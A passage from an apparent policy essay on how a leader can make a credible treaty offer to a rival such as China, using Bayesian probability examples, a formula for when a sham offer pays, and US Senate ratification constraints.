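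The leader should also avoid announcing a hostile measure with the offer. Suppose the rival sees a 20 percent chance that the leader is sincere, and a sincere leader is three times as likely as an exploitative one to make a particular offer. The offer alone raises that chance to 43 percent. If the leader also announces a new export ban, which exploitative leaders are twice as likely to impose, it rises only to 27 percent. Officials may think the ban is too urgent to postpone, and the rival could drag out the talks to delay it, though a short deadline would limit the delay. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy in December 2026 as torn between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls strictly, so the rival might doubt even a promise to delay the ban.

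The last safeguard is a commitment to sign if the rival accepts. A sham offer is dangerous to its sender only if the sender can't escape from it. The earlier test for a sham offer, with p the chance of acceptance, B the praise and D the damage, therefore needs one more term: e, the chance of getting out after the rival accepts. If escape costs nothing, the sham pays when

(1 − p)B > p(1 − e)D

With p at 20 percent, B at 1 and D at 9, a leader that bluffs loses if it has no escape, but gains if its chance of escape, e, is above 56 percent. Publishing the full text and promising to sign it unchanged would reduce e, but the leader would give up the chance to correct mistakes or bargain for more.

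An American president can't guarantee that the United States will join a treaty or stay in it, because two-thirds of the Senate must approve it and a later president may withdraw, as happened with the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. A president could ask the Senate to approve the text before China had answered, so that the agreement would take effect as soon as Beijing joined. Getting approval from 67 senators would be very difficult, but Chinese officials could see from the vote how much the president had been willing to give up to win it.
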